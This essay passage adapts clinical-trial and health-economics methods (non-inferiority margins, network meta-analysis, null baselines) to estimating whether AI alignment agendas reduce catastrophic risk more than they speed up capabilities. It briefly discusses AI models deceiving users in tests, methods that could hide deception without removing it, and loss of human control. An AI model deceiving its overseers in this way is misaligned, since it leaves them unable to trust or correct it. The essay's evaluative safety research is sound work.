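The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) illustrates how regulators set a margin. Pooled placebo-controlled trials showed that streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug, lowered mortality after a heart attack by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1. Regulators wanted a new drug, reteplase, to keep at least half of that lower limit, so its trial had to rule out mortality more than 1.05 points higher than on streptokinase. The trial did so, and the FDA approved reteplase.

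Suppose that later developers each compare a new drug only with the one before it and keep the same margin. If each drug is 1 point worse than its predecessor, the four drugs reduce mortality by 2.6, 1.6, 0.6 and −0.4 points compared with placebo. Large enough trials would correctly find each new drug non-inferior to the previous one, yet more patients would die on the last drug than on placebo. Requiring each drug to keep half of its predecessor's effect would prevent this, but only if regulators know that effect.

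Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated chains of eleven trials to see how often drift might happen. The first trial compared a drug with placebo, and each later trial compared a new drug with the approved drug that seemed best, requiring the new drug to keep half of that drug's effect. When each drug's effect stayed constant from trial to trial, at most 6% of chains led to the approval of an ineffective drug. When the share of patients who could benefit fell steadily from 95% to 45%, that figure reached 16.3% in the worst case, and up to 4.9% of chains led to the approval of a harmful drug. If analysts in that setting also ignored the uncertainty about the comparison drug's effect, as many as 48% of chains led to the approval of an ineffective drug.

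Among the chains examined in detail, those that went wrong tended to begin with a higher estimate of the first drug's effect. Every simulated chain started with an effective drug that had been tested against a placebo. Without a placebo trial, even the first drug could be harmful.

### Linking treatments through a placebo

Researchers can compare two drugs that no trial has compared directly if both have been compared with placebo:

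effect of A over B = effect of A over placebo − effect of B over placebo

If the two trials are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard errors) add:

variance of A over B = variance of A over placebo + variance of B over placebo

An indirect comparison is therefore less precise than either of the trials behind it. The same method can show whether a drug helps at all, even if no trial has compared it with placebo:

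effect of A over placebo = effect of A over B + effect of B over placebo

Everson-Stewart and Emerson give an example from lung cancer. In an early trial, patients who did not receive docetaxel had 1.78 times the death rate of those who did, with a 95% interval from 1.14 to 2.86. A later trial compared pemetrexed with docetaxel. The standard error of the logarithm of the death rate ratio was 0.23 in the early trial and about 0.1 in the later one.

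If the later trial had found the two drugs exactly equal, the estimate for pemetrexed over placebo would also be 1.78, with a standard error of √(0.23² + 0.1²), or 0.25, and an interval of about 1.09 to 2.91. The early trial would account for 84% of the estimate's variance, so further trials of pemetrexed against docetaxel would barely narrow the interval.

A network meta-analysis extends this arithmetic to many treatments by combining direct and indirect comparisons. For example, trials of four drugs, A to D, might show that B prevents one more death per 100 patients than A, C one more than B, and D two more than C, each with a standard error of 0.5. If nobody has compared any of them with placebo, all four could be harmful. Suppose a new trial then compares B with placebo and its estimate has a standard error of 1. The table shows two possible results, in deaths prevented per 100 patients.

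| Drug | Compared with B | Compared with placebo if B prevents −2 | 95% interval | Compared with placebo if B prevents +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −3 | −5.2 to −0.8 | +2 |
| B | 0 | −2 | −4.0 to 0.0 | +3 |
| C | +1 | −1 | −3.2 to +1.2 | +4 |
| D | +3 | +1 | −1.4 to +3.4 | +6 |

One placebo trial is enough to estimate the effect of every drug in the network, but some estimates are less certain than others. The estimate for D has a variance of 1.5, because the placebo trial of B contributes 1 and each of the two comparisons linking D to B adds 0.25. If B causes two deaths per 100, A is almost certainly harmful, but D could be harmful or beneficial.

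The method assumes that each drug would have the same effect in every trial's patients. Suppose B prevents three deaths per 100 among the very ill patients in the placebo trial, but causes one per 100 among the healthier patients in the other trials. The last column would then show A preventing two deaths per 100, when it causes two per 100 in the healthier patients. The order of the drugs is still correct, but A's estimated effect has the wrong sign. If the differences between drugs also varied with the patients' health, the order could be wrong too.

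Standard treatment can change between trials even when the patients are similar. The FDA's 2016 guidance gives the example of ACE inhibitors, which lowered mortality from heart failure in trials done before beta blockers became standard. Nobody knows whether adding an ACE inhibitor would have the same effect today. The guidance suggests that relative risks tend to vary less than absolute differences when background death rates change, but that doesn't help if a treatment benefits some patients and harms others.

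Starch may be such a treatment. *Resuscitation fluid types in sepsis, surgical, and trauma patients*, a network meta-analysis, found the highest mortality with low-molecular-weight starch in all three groups. But in patients with traumatic brain injury, the same starch was associated with better survival than albumin or balanced crystalloids. There is a similar dispute about CAST. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts that flecainide harmed the patients CAST studied but argues that doctors wrongly extended the result to other kinds of heart disease.

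### What carries over to AI research

The same arithmetic applies to alignment agendas, with a comparison between one agenda and doing nothing in place of the placebo trial. As with pemetrexed, most of the uncertainty would probably come from that one comparison, so ranking the agendas more precisely would do little to show whether any of them does more good than doing nothing.

The assumption of constant effects is harder to defend in AI than in medicine because AI systems change so quickly. Even if someone showed that RLHF had reduced risk in the language models of 2022, that result might not hold for the models of 2026, so it would not be a safe reference point for ranking agendas tested on the newer models.

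Surrogate outcomes can mislead researchers in both fields. Alignment experiments can be better than medical ones in one respect, because researchers can train copies of the same model with and without a new method, then measure how often each copy deceives its users in a test. But fewer deceptive answers in a test may not mean a lower risk of catastrophe, just as fewer extra heartbeats did not mean fewer deaths. A method could hide the signs of a problem without fixing it, or make developers confident enough to deploy a system they should have held back.

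Doctors discovered their mistake about extra heartbeats by counting deaths. The first report on encainide and flecainide covered 1,455 patients and 78 deaths. No one can count catastrophes this way, because an irreversible loss of human control over AI would happen at most once. An untreated group is also hard to set up. One patient's pills don't affect other patients, but any AI developer can use a published alignment method, including those meant to serve as controls.

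Any estimate of what would happen without an agenda therefore has to rely largely on models and expert judgement, which makes it similar to the comparators that E10 calls treacherous. E10 allows such comparators when an effect is dramatic, follows quickly and is unlikely to have happened by itself, as with general anaesthesia. RLHF's effect on the usefulness of language models might meet that standard, but no agenda's effect on the risk of catastrophe comes close to meeting it.

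## Defining what doing nothing means for a research agenda

"Not pursuing an agenda" is a vaguer comparison than a placebo, because the researchers and the funder would do something else instead, and other people might reach the same results. An evaluator has to settle what would happen otherwise before estimating the agenda's effect, since the answer can change whether the estimate is positive or negative.

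### Five baselines for one agenda

The made-up agenda used earlier to illustrate the formula had a net effect of +0.03 percentage points when it brought dangerous capabilities forward by half a month. That result assumed its researchers would otherwise have no effect on AI. In the table, only that assumption changes, and all the numbers are invented.

| What happens without the agenda | What the baseline is for | Effect of that alternative | Net effect of the agenda |
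|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers leave AI | Judging the research by itself | 0 | +0.03 |
| They move to other safety work | Allocating safety researchers | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| They move to capabilities work | Judging whether to keep people out of capabilities work | −0.06 | +0.09 |
| Others find the same results later | Judging how much the agenda changes | +0.024 | +0.006 |
| The safety field never existed | Judging the field's record | 0 | −0.20 (whole field) |

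In this example, the agenda scores lowest against other safety work, which removes more risk with less speedup. It scores highest against capabilities work, but even an agenda that achieved nothing would score +0.06 against that baseline, because it would keep its researchers from working on capabilities.

The last row gives the total effect of the whole field, assuming that the field removed 2.0 points of risk, brought dangerous capabilities forward by 18 months, at 0.10 points of harm per month, and did 0.4 points of other harm. The total is negative even though this agenda's own effect is positive.

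For a funding decision, the do-nothing baseline is a forecast of what the researchers would do instead, usually a mixture of several alternatives. If half would move to other safety work, 30% to capabilities and 20% out of AI, their alternative work would be worth +0.007 points and the agenda's net effect would be +0.023 points. If nobody would go into capabilities, the net effect would be negative if more than 60% would move to other safety work.

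The same forecast has to include what the funder would otherwise do with the money. If the funder would spend it on another agenda, and the baseline includes that agenda's effect, also subtracting the full cost would count the money twice.

Most of the evidence on what researchers would otherwise do concerns how they entered the field. Bergal (2026) reports a 2023 survey by the funder Coefficient Giving, where she works, in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or were likely to, 60% listed a programme her team funded among their four main influences. She warns that the sample came partly from organisations that run such programmes. The stories in the post fit different rows of the table. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at a trading firm. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance,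 thinks he would probably have entered the field anyway, but later.

Experienced alignment researchers have other options. According to a comment under Bergal's post, about eight times as many alumni of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, work in safety as in capabilities. Other safety work is therefore a likely alternative, though it need not be alignment. Nguyen and peterbarnett (2026) point out in *PSA* that much of the safety community works in areas such as capability evaluations, risk assessment and policy.

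### Modelling the untreated course

To estimate what would happen under the WHO's null, analysts need a natural history model, which describes how a disease develops in untreated people. Murray and colleagues cite one for breast cancer in the Netherlands and call for clear standards for building more.

An equivalent model for alignment would describe what would happen without a group of agendas, including when dangerous capabilities would arrive, how widely companies would deploy systems with those capabilities, and which failures companies would fix for their own reasons. These fixes matter because some problems, like some illnesses, go away without the treatment being studied. Suppose a class of failures carries 1 point of risk, and customer complaints would lead companies to remove 0.7 points. An agenda that raises the reduction to 0.8 points has a safety gain of only 0.1 points.

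Murray and colleagues expect a null to transfer between populations more easily than a baseline of current practice, which varies with the treatments each population already has. But they accept that a null still depends on the health system and the pattern of disease, so they propose separate nulls for groups of similar populations. An AI baseline also depends on circumstances, which change over time, so it needs a date.

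### Agendas that change each other's effects

Because the null removes a whole group of interventions, each option compared with it has to include everything needed to produce its effect. Murray and colleagues give the example of a drug that reduces complications after coronary bypass surgery. The drug would be useless without the surgery, so the intervention to compare with the null is the surgery plus the drug.

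Their tuberculosis example shows how to handle interventions that can be used alone or together. One is BCG vaccination at 50%, 75% or 100% coverage, and the other is DOTS, which treats patients who come forward, under direct observation. The analysts list seven options: the three levels of vaccination, DOTS alone, and DOTS with each level. Vaccination leaves fewer cases to treat, which lowers the variable cost of treatment but not its fixed cost. Vaccination also prevents fewer deaths where treatment is available, because many of the people it protects would have been cured anyway.

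Murray and colleagues multiply the effects of vaccination and treatment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people would die with neither programme, vaccination prevents 40% of deaths, and treatment prevents 60% of those that remain. Vaccination alone would save 40 people and treatment alone would save 60, but both together would save only 76, because 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 24 people would still die. Adding vaccination to treatment therefore saves 16 more people, less than half of the 40 that vaccination saves alone.

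In the published example, the best sequence as the budget grows starts with vaccination at 50% coverage, then adds DOTS, then raises vaccination coverage to 75% and finally 100%. DOTS alone never appears in this sequence, so an evaluator who considered it only by itself would have missed that it belongs in every package after the first.

Other interventions need each other. Dakin and Gray mention the breast cancer drug trastuzumab and the HER2 test that identifies which patients it suits. The test does no good if nobody will treat the patients it identifies. Two alignment agendas could be related in this way if one detects deceptive behaviour in a model and the other removes it. In this invented example, both leak a little into capabilities:

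| Option | Net effect |
|---|---|
| Neither agenda | 0 |
| Detection only | −0.01 |
| Removal only | −0.02 |
| Both | +0.08 |

A funder who compared each agenda alone with doing nothing would reject both. One who assumed that the other agenda would go ahead would credit detection with +0.10 and removal with +0.09. Those credits total 0.19, more than twice what the two agendas achieve together. A funder who uses the table avoids both errors by choosing among the four options, without dividing the credit between the agendas.

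If two funders each support one agenda and the funder of removal pulls out, only detection is left, which is worse than having neither. So the baseline for either grant depends on how likely the other grant is to continue.

Listing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten agendas have 1,024 possible combinations. Dakin and Gray show that an interaction changes the decision only if it is large enough to change which option has the highest net benefit. They also find that large interactions are more common between treatments given to the same patients. As a rule of thumb, an evaluator of alignment research could therefore start with agendas that target the same failure or that developers would apply to the same model. Agendas may also interact by competing for the same researchers and computing power, as treatments do when they share hospital staff.

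### Results that others would have found

People often argue that someone else would soon have made a discovery anyway, but they tend to apply this argument only to the benefits of research or only to its harms. In a discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*, one commenter doubts that the safety movement did much to advance interpretability, because companies had commercial reasons to pursue it. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* criticises researchers who play down the harm of capabilities work by saying it would happen soon enough anyway.

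If a result would have arrived soon without the agenda, an evaluation has to discount the result's benefits and harms alike. In the illustrative agenda, the benefits are 0.10 points and the harms are 0.07. Suppose others would have produced 80% of these effects.

| Discount applied to | Benefits | Harms | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.07 | +0.03 |
| Harms only | 0.10 | 0.014 | +0.086 |
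| Benefits only | 0.02 | 0.07 | −0.05 |
| Both | 0.02 | 0.014 | +0.006 |

A defender of the agenda can nearly triple its estimated value by discounting only the harms, and a critic can make it negative by discounting only the benefits. Applying the same discount to both shrinks the estimate but can't change its sign.

The expected delay also limits how much the agenda can speed up dangerous capabilities. If a competitor would have found the same training method a month later, the agenda can hardly have brought those capabilities forward by more than a month. But a safety result that arrives a month early is worth little unless developers deploy a dangerous system during that month or other researchers build on the result in the meantime.

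An evaluator can legitimately discount benefits and harms by different amounts for what would have happened anyway, if they come from different results. An agenda might produce a test for deception that no company would have paid for, and a faster way to train models that several companies were about to find. The evaluator should then discount the harm much more than the benefit. But this requires evidence about each result, and it doesn't work when the same result causes both the benefit and the harm. RLHF made models both safer and more useful, so anyone who thinks it was inevitable has to discount both effects.

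The rule also applies to whatever the researchers would do instead, because other people might have done that work too. If only the agenda is discounted by 80%, it contributes +0.006 points, slightly less than the +0.007 from the mixture of alternative jobs described above, so it appears to do harm. If those jobs are given the same discount, they contribute only +0.0014, and the agenda again contributes more.

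### Objections to comparing with nothing

One objection to the null is that nobody has observed it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that estimating it is technically challenging, but reply that comparisons with current practice are often hypothetical too. The benefits of hepatitis B vaccination come years later, so evaluators have to assume that today's treatments will still be in use. Analysts also commonly value a saved life using today's death rates, although life expectancy at birth has historically turned out 10 to 20 years longer than those rates imply.

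Alignment agendas have the same problem, because the systems that matter most may not exist yet, and "current practice" will have changed by the time they do. Still, imagining the next two years without one team's work requires far fewer guesses than imagining the last twenty without any safety research.

Another objection is that comparing every option with doing nothing can hide the choices a decision-maker has. *Thresholds for the cost–effectiveness of interventions* (Marseille, Larson and colleagues, 2015) gives three examples from Zambia. Averting a DALY costs 29 international dollars with bednets against malaria, up to 127 with syphilis screening and treatment in pregnancy, and 963 with antiretroviral drugs for HIV. All three count as highly cost-effective by a common WHO standard, which requires a cost below annual income per person, about 1,684 dollars. Yet the same money averts 33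 times as many DALYs when spent on bednets as when spent on antiretrovirals.

A funder could make the same mistake by approving every agenda that beats doing nothing. The problem is mainly the threshold for approval, rather than the use of doing nothing as a baseline. Measuring ratios from the same baseline lets a funder see that bednets do far more per dollar, and Marseille and colleagues see advantages in ranking interventions by their ratios. Their example is slightly inconsistent, because they describe all three programmes as compared with doing nothing, but the figure for antiretrovirals comes from a comparison with a cheap antibiotic.

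Murray and colleagues concede that current practice remains the better comparator for narrow decisions, such as whether one country should adopt a new drug, but they suggest also reporting the comparison with the null. An alignment funder could likewise compare each grant with real alternatives when choosing what to fund, then compare the chosen grant with the null to check that it does more good than harm.

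### One grant or the whole field

The case that safety work has done harm rests heavily on the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that writings on AI doom inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI, and that the same writings later alarmed activists. Ben's Bites' *A deep dive into the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI, and Anthropic*, summarizing a New York Times report, says that the people who most feared AI decided they should be the ones to build it. Schmied thinks safety activity contributed to the three companies "to varying extents", and lists talent pipelines, funding and publicity alongside technical research as ways it can speed up AI. So even if the movement's role in founding the companies was a serious mistake, much of the blame may belong to activities other than alignment research.

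One commenter on Bergal's post argues that if the three companies count, efforts to bring people into the field have probably been "strongly net negative to date". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replies that anyone who counts harms that broadly has to count benefits just as broadly, including the public understanding of AI risk that the movement created. He still thinks the total could plausibly be negative. Bergal thinks that without the movement the world would have gained little useful time and would be facing the risks with less understanding of them.

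They disagree about what would have happened without the field. In online debates, guesses at how much later AI would have developed without the early safety movement range from about six months to more than a decade. At the illustrative h of 0.10 points per month, the harm would range from about 0.6 points to more than 12. However, a month of delay would probably do less good in a world without safety researchers, because fewer people would use it to make AI safer. An evaluator who removes the field from the baseline therefore can't keep the same h.

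Bergal argues that the safety movement will speed up AI much less in the future than it did in the past, because AI now attracts so much money and interest from people with no connection to the movement. This seems right for most research grants. When few people took advanced AI seriously, persuading one founder or investor could matter a great deal, but that is harder to repeat now that the industry exists. An unusually original researcher could still speed up AI by more than this argument implies.

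The consistency rule applies here too, because safety work has also become more crowded. *Building the field of AI safety* estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017 and more than a thousand did in 2025. One more person would have added 2 or 3% to the field in 2017 and less than 0.1% in 2025, so the benefit of adding someone has probably fallen as well. Bergal's argument supports the view that the net effect is positive only if the harm has fallen more than the benefit.

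Another commenter on her post tries to compare the two with a made-up example. There are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a training programme sends 500 more people to each side, which improves the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. A better ratio doesn't necessarily mean less risk, because the programme has also added 500 people who speed up AI. Whether 500 more safety researchers make up for that depends on B, h and t. It also depends on the baseline, since people who would have joined a capabilities team anyway don't add to the programme's harm.

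A grant made now can't undo the founding of OpenAI, so the field's record matters to a funder mainly as evidence about what similar work tends to do. Bergal recommends judging individual projects by their effects on specific groups of people, and thinks even sceptics of the field could find some worth supporting. That suits a small grant, which leaves everything else roughly as it was, but it suits a very large funder less well. Bergal's team alone gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and a decision about that whole budget could change how many people work on safety, what they work on and which companies hire them. Adding up the estimated effects of each grant would miss those changes, so the funder would need to compare whole portfolios, as the WHO does with vaccination and treatment.

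## Measuring what an agenda adds to safety and to capabilities

After choosing a baseline, an evaluator still has to estimate the other two terms in the formula for net effect, which are the agenda's safety gain, B, and the number of months, t, by which it brings dangerous capabilities forward. Experiments show how a method changes a model's test scores, and the evaluator has to work out from those changes how the agenda affects catastrophic risk and the pace of AI.

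### Reporting both effects together

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) asked safety researchers to report how much each new method changes a safety metric and how much it changes general capabilities, such as accuracy at classifying ordinary images. In their terms, a method improves the safety-capabilities balance if it makes a model safer than an equally capable model would be without the method.

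Their example is anomaly detection, in which a model has to recognise inputs unlike its training data. They plotted the accuracy of image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, against how well the same models detected anomalies. Among ordinary models, the more accurate ones were also better at detecting anomalies. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each extra point of accuracy usually comes with two extra points of anomaly detection. A method that adds 3 points of accuracy and 6 of detection has done nothing special for safety, because any other method that added 3 points of accuracy would probably have done the same. A method that adds 4 points of detection and no accuracy has improved safety relative to capabilities.

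Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote a questionnaire for authors to fill in about their own papers, and six of its items concern the balance between safety and capabilities. Authors explain how the work helps safety more than capabilities, and name one way it could speed up capabilities or bring catastrophic risks closer. They then tick boxes to show whether the work makes progress on standard capabilities tasks, helps with general goals such as reasoning or efficiency, studies an ability that correlates with general intelligence in people, or improves safety by improving capabilities.

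In one sample questionnaire, researchers assess their own paper, which tests moral behaviour in text adventure games. They disclose that they modified a popular software library to generate text from the language model GPT-2 more efficiently, and that this contributes to capabilities research. They still leave the efficiency box empty because other tools already gave similar speedups. That may be right, but it relies on the researchers' judgement of what would have happened without their own work.

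Some researchers argue that they need to advance capabilities in order to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that the rest of the field will supply those advances, since capabilities research is not neglected. This is a good reason for safety researchers not to spend their time on capabilities. But it also implies that a safety paper that advances capabilities does less harm than it seems to, because others would soon have made the same advance.

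### How closely safety benchmarks track capabilities

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capabilities. If the benchmarks don't, a company can train a bigger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

They began with a table that had a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capabilities benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark would not count for more just because its scores were more spread out. They then found the table's first principal component, which is the weighted combination of columns on which the models differ most. For the 26 chat models in the study, it explains 70.8% of the variation. A model's capabilities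 score is

s_i = w_1 x_i1 + w_2 x_i2 + … + w_12 x_i12

where x_ij is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j and w_j is that benchmark's weight. Llama-3 70B Instruct scored 4.58 and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56.

Finally, they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, scoring every benchmark so that higher meant safer. Spearman's rank correlation between the capabilities ranking and a safety ranking is 100% if they are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

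| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| LMSYS Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
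| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking acts in games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capabilities. MT-Bench scores also had a 79.8% correlation with training compute. More capable models scored worse on the sycophancy and weapons knowledge benchmarks. The weapons result is unsurprising, because that benchmark gives higher scores to models that know less about weapons.

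Ren and colleagues argue that MT-Bench's 78.7% correlation with the combined capabilities score is high because the capabilities benchmarks have an average correlation of only 67.5% with one another. This comparison is slightly unfair to MT-Bench, since a benchmark usually correlates better with a combined score than with another single benchmark. The combined score explains 70.8% of the variation in its component benchmarks, so its typical correlation with them must be about 84%. MT-Bench's correlation is close to that, so it is still high. The weaker correlations are less certain. Ren and colleagues call correlations below 40% low, but with 26 models, a correlation of 40% has a 95% interval from about 0 to 70%.

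### Correlations across models and the effect of a method

These correlations describe how existing models differ from one another. An evaluator needs to know how applying a method changes a given model, and that effect can differ considerably from the pattern across models.

A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. The Brier score, a common measure of the quality of such predictions, combines calibration with accuracy. In the study, it has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, so it ranks models in nearly the same order as accuracy does. But a researcher who improves one model's calibration without making it more accurate also improves its Brier score, and the high correlation would wrongly suggest that this researcher had advanced capabilities. A measure of calibration error alone has only a 20.1% correlation with accuracy.

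A low or negative correlation doesn't rule out a spillover either. More capable models are more sycophantic, yet a method that stops a model from agreeing with its users' mistakes could also make its answers more accurate. Correlations can also reflect other differences between models. A company that can afford more computing power may also do more safety training, which would make capabilities and safety rise together even if neither affected the other.

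The correlations still help estimate what would happen without an agenda. If a safety score rises with capabilities, the next generation of models will probably do better on it whether or not anyone pursues the agenda, so less of the improvement belongs in B. This justifies Ren and colleagues' recommendation to work on problems that will persist as models grow. But their conclusion that alignment theory is a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research doesn't follow, because a benchmark can be a poor measure of alignment even if the research behind it reduces risk.

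The direct way to measure a method's effect is to compare copies of the same model, as described earlier, and test them for both safety and capabilities.

### A good ratio can still mean harm

Suppose a researcher finds that a method adds ten points of safety for every point of capabilities. The method might still do more harm than good, because the two kinds of points measure different things. In this invented example, each safety point lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.005 percentage points, each capability point brings dangerous capabilities forward by 0.8 months, and the method does no other harm.

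| Method | Safety points | Capability points | N if h = 0.10 | N if h = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 2 | −0.060 | +0.020 |
| Q | 6 | 0.3 | +0.006 | +0.018 |
| R | 3 | 0 | +0.015 | +0.015 |

If each month of speedup adds 0.10 points of risk, a method needs 16 safety points per capability point to break even. P's ratio is 10, so it does harm despite having by far the largest safety gain. If each month adds 0.05 points, a method needs a ratio of only 8, and P becomes the best of the three. R has no ratio because its capability gain is zero.

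R is also the only method whose net effect has a sign that doesn't depend on h. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention a stricter standard for cautious researchers, which is to avoid capability spillovers altogether. That standard is more useful than a high ratio for establishing the sign, because if a method adds nothing to capabilities and has no other harms, any reduction in risk makes its net effect positive.

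People can also disagree about whether a change counts as a safety gain. *Position* gives the example of hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. Someone worried about misinformation will want a model to hallucinate less, while someone worried about an AI takeover may object that this makes the model more competent and therefore more dangerous.

### Converting a capability gain into months

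Capability gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). If a method is applied to a model trained with computing power C, then C′ is the estimated computing power that an unmodified model would have needed in training to reach the same score. The CEG is C′ divided by C. Most of the techniques they reviewed had a CEG above 5 on at least some benchmarks, including several that cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

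To turn this into time, an evaluator needs to know how fast the field would have made the same gain anyway. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by a research group that tracks AI trends, explains the usual measure, effective compute. It is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency gained from better software. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, then

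t = 12 × ln(CEG) / ln(g)

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that each year, training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold and efficiency has improved two- to sixfold. Together, these amount to a 10- to 30-fold increase in effective compute a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold for efficiency, with a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a still higher figure for how quickly developers learn to match existing models with less compute. The table assumes fivefold annual growth in training compute throughout.

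| Efficiency gain per year | g | t for a CEG of 1.05 | t for a CEG of 2 | t for a CEG of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 5 | 11 days | 5.2 months | 15.5 months |
| 2× | 10 | 8 days | 3.6 months | 10.8 months |
| 6× | 30 | 5 days | 2.4 months | 7.3 months |
| 60× | 300 | 3 days | 1.5 months | 4.4 months |

The estimates of efficiency differ by a factor of 60, but those of t differ by a factor of less than 4, because the formula uses logarithms. The CEG is a bigger problem because it depends on the benchmark. Toolformer, a method that teaches a model to use tools such as a calculator, has a CEG above 20 on some benchmarks and no clear gain in translation. Davidson and colleagues warn that matching the effect of extra training on one benchmark doesn't make a method as useful overall as that training. A CEG can also be large only because extra training hardly helps on that benchmark.

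A spillover measured in a small model may also give the wrong CEG for a large one, because the benefits of some innovations grow with scale. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two such innovations could account for most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023.

Recent progress makes the conversion to months even less certain. OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of its models, a measure of how badly they predict unseen text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, calculates that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A spillover that lowered the loss by 0.002 would have been worth just over a month of progress at the old rate, but less than five days at the new one. In the earlier made-up example, where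 an agenda broke even at 0.8 months, this difference alone would determine whether the agenda did more good than harm.

The faster rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argues that the jump matches public information that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a METR note about two broader capability indices that show no such break. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output.

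Strictly, the formula should use the rate of AI progress at the time dangerous capabilities arrive, since that rate determines how much sooner they arrive. If progress is much faster by then, a fixed gain in efficiency will bring them forward by fewer months, although each month may carry more risk. The formula also assumes that leading developers adopt the method, that its efficiency gain extends to dangerous capabilities, and that nobody else would have found the method first. Each of these assumptions tends to make t too large.

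### What an evaluator could have missed in 2023

Measurements can also err in the other direction, because a method can lead to advances that nobody can test for when it first appears. Process supervision, which OpenAI presented in 2023 partly as alignment work, may be an example. As Davidson and colleagues describe it, a language model writes many solutions to a maths problem, and a second model, the verifier, picks the best. Developers had previously trained verifiers on whether the final answer was correct, which also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right result. Under process supervision, people check each step of the reasoning, and the verifier learns from their judgements.

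Training a model with feedback on each step of its solutions beat outcome-based training by about 8 percentage points on a maths benchmark. A model with roughly 200 times as much pretraining compute had gained 20 points, so Davidson and colleagues estimated the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) as 200^(8/20), or about 8. The extra training used only about 0.001% as much compute as pretraining, though people had to label 800,000 steps. If effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, a CEG of 8 equals about seven months of growth, but only for mathematics. Ren and colleagues cite this kind of research as an example of "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than people, becoming a name for improving maths scores.

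Developers later built reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The benefits of this training went well beyond mathematics. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. They had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) finds strong evidence that progress sped up on three of four capability metrics, driven by reasoning models. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on Epoch's own index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two.

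Neither Lorica nor Epoch AI traces these gains to process supervision. The 2023 work used feedback on each step to train a verifier that chose among finished solutions, not to improve the model that wrote them through reinforcement learning. A verifier can supply the rewards for such training, so a connection is plausible, but any estimate of how much process supervision contributed is a guess. Even a small share could matter. If reasoning training brought dangerous capabilities forward by a year and process supervision was responsible for 5% of that (both figures are invented), its later spillover would be 0.6 months, or 0.06 points of risk at an h of 0.10 points per month.

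Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that early safety work can improve safety years later, because safety features are hard to add to a finished system. An evaluator who includes a guess about later capabilities spillovers therefore also has to include one about later safety gains.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, so it would not have revealed the effect of reasoning training even in hindsight. Alignment methods are also often applied after pretraining, so an evaluator who relied on loss alone could completely miss their effects on capabilities.

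### A study that measured both sides

Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) comes closer than most papers to reporting both numbers that Hendrycks and Mazeika asked for. Chen et al. used Claude Opus 4.8 as the model for AI agents that do alignment research by themselves. Teams of five agents worked on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small open model with it for about half an hour, saw the results and tried again, repeating this cycle for up to 48 hours.

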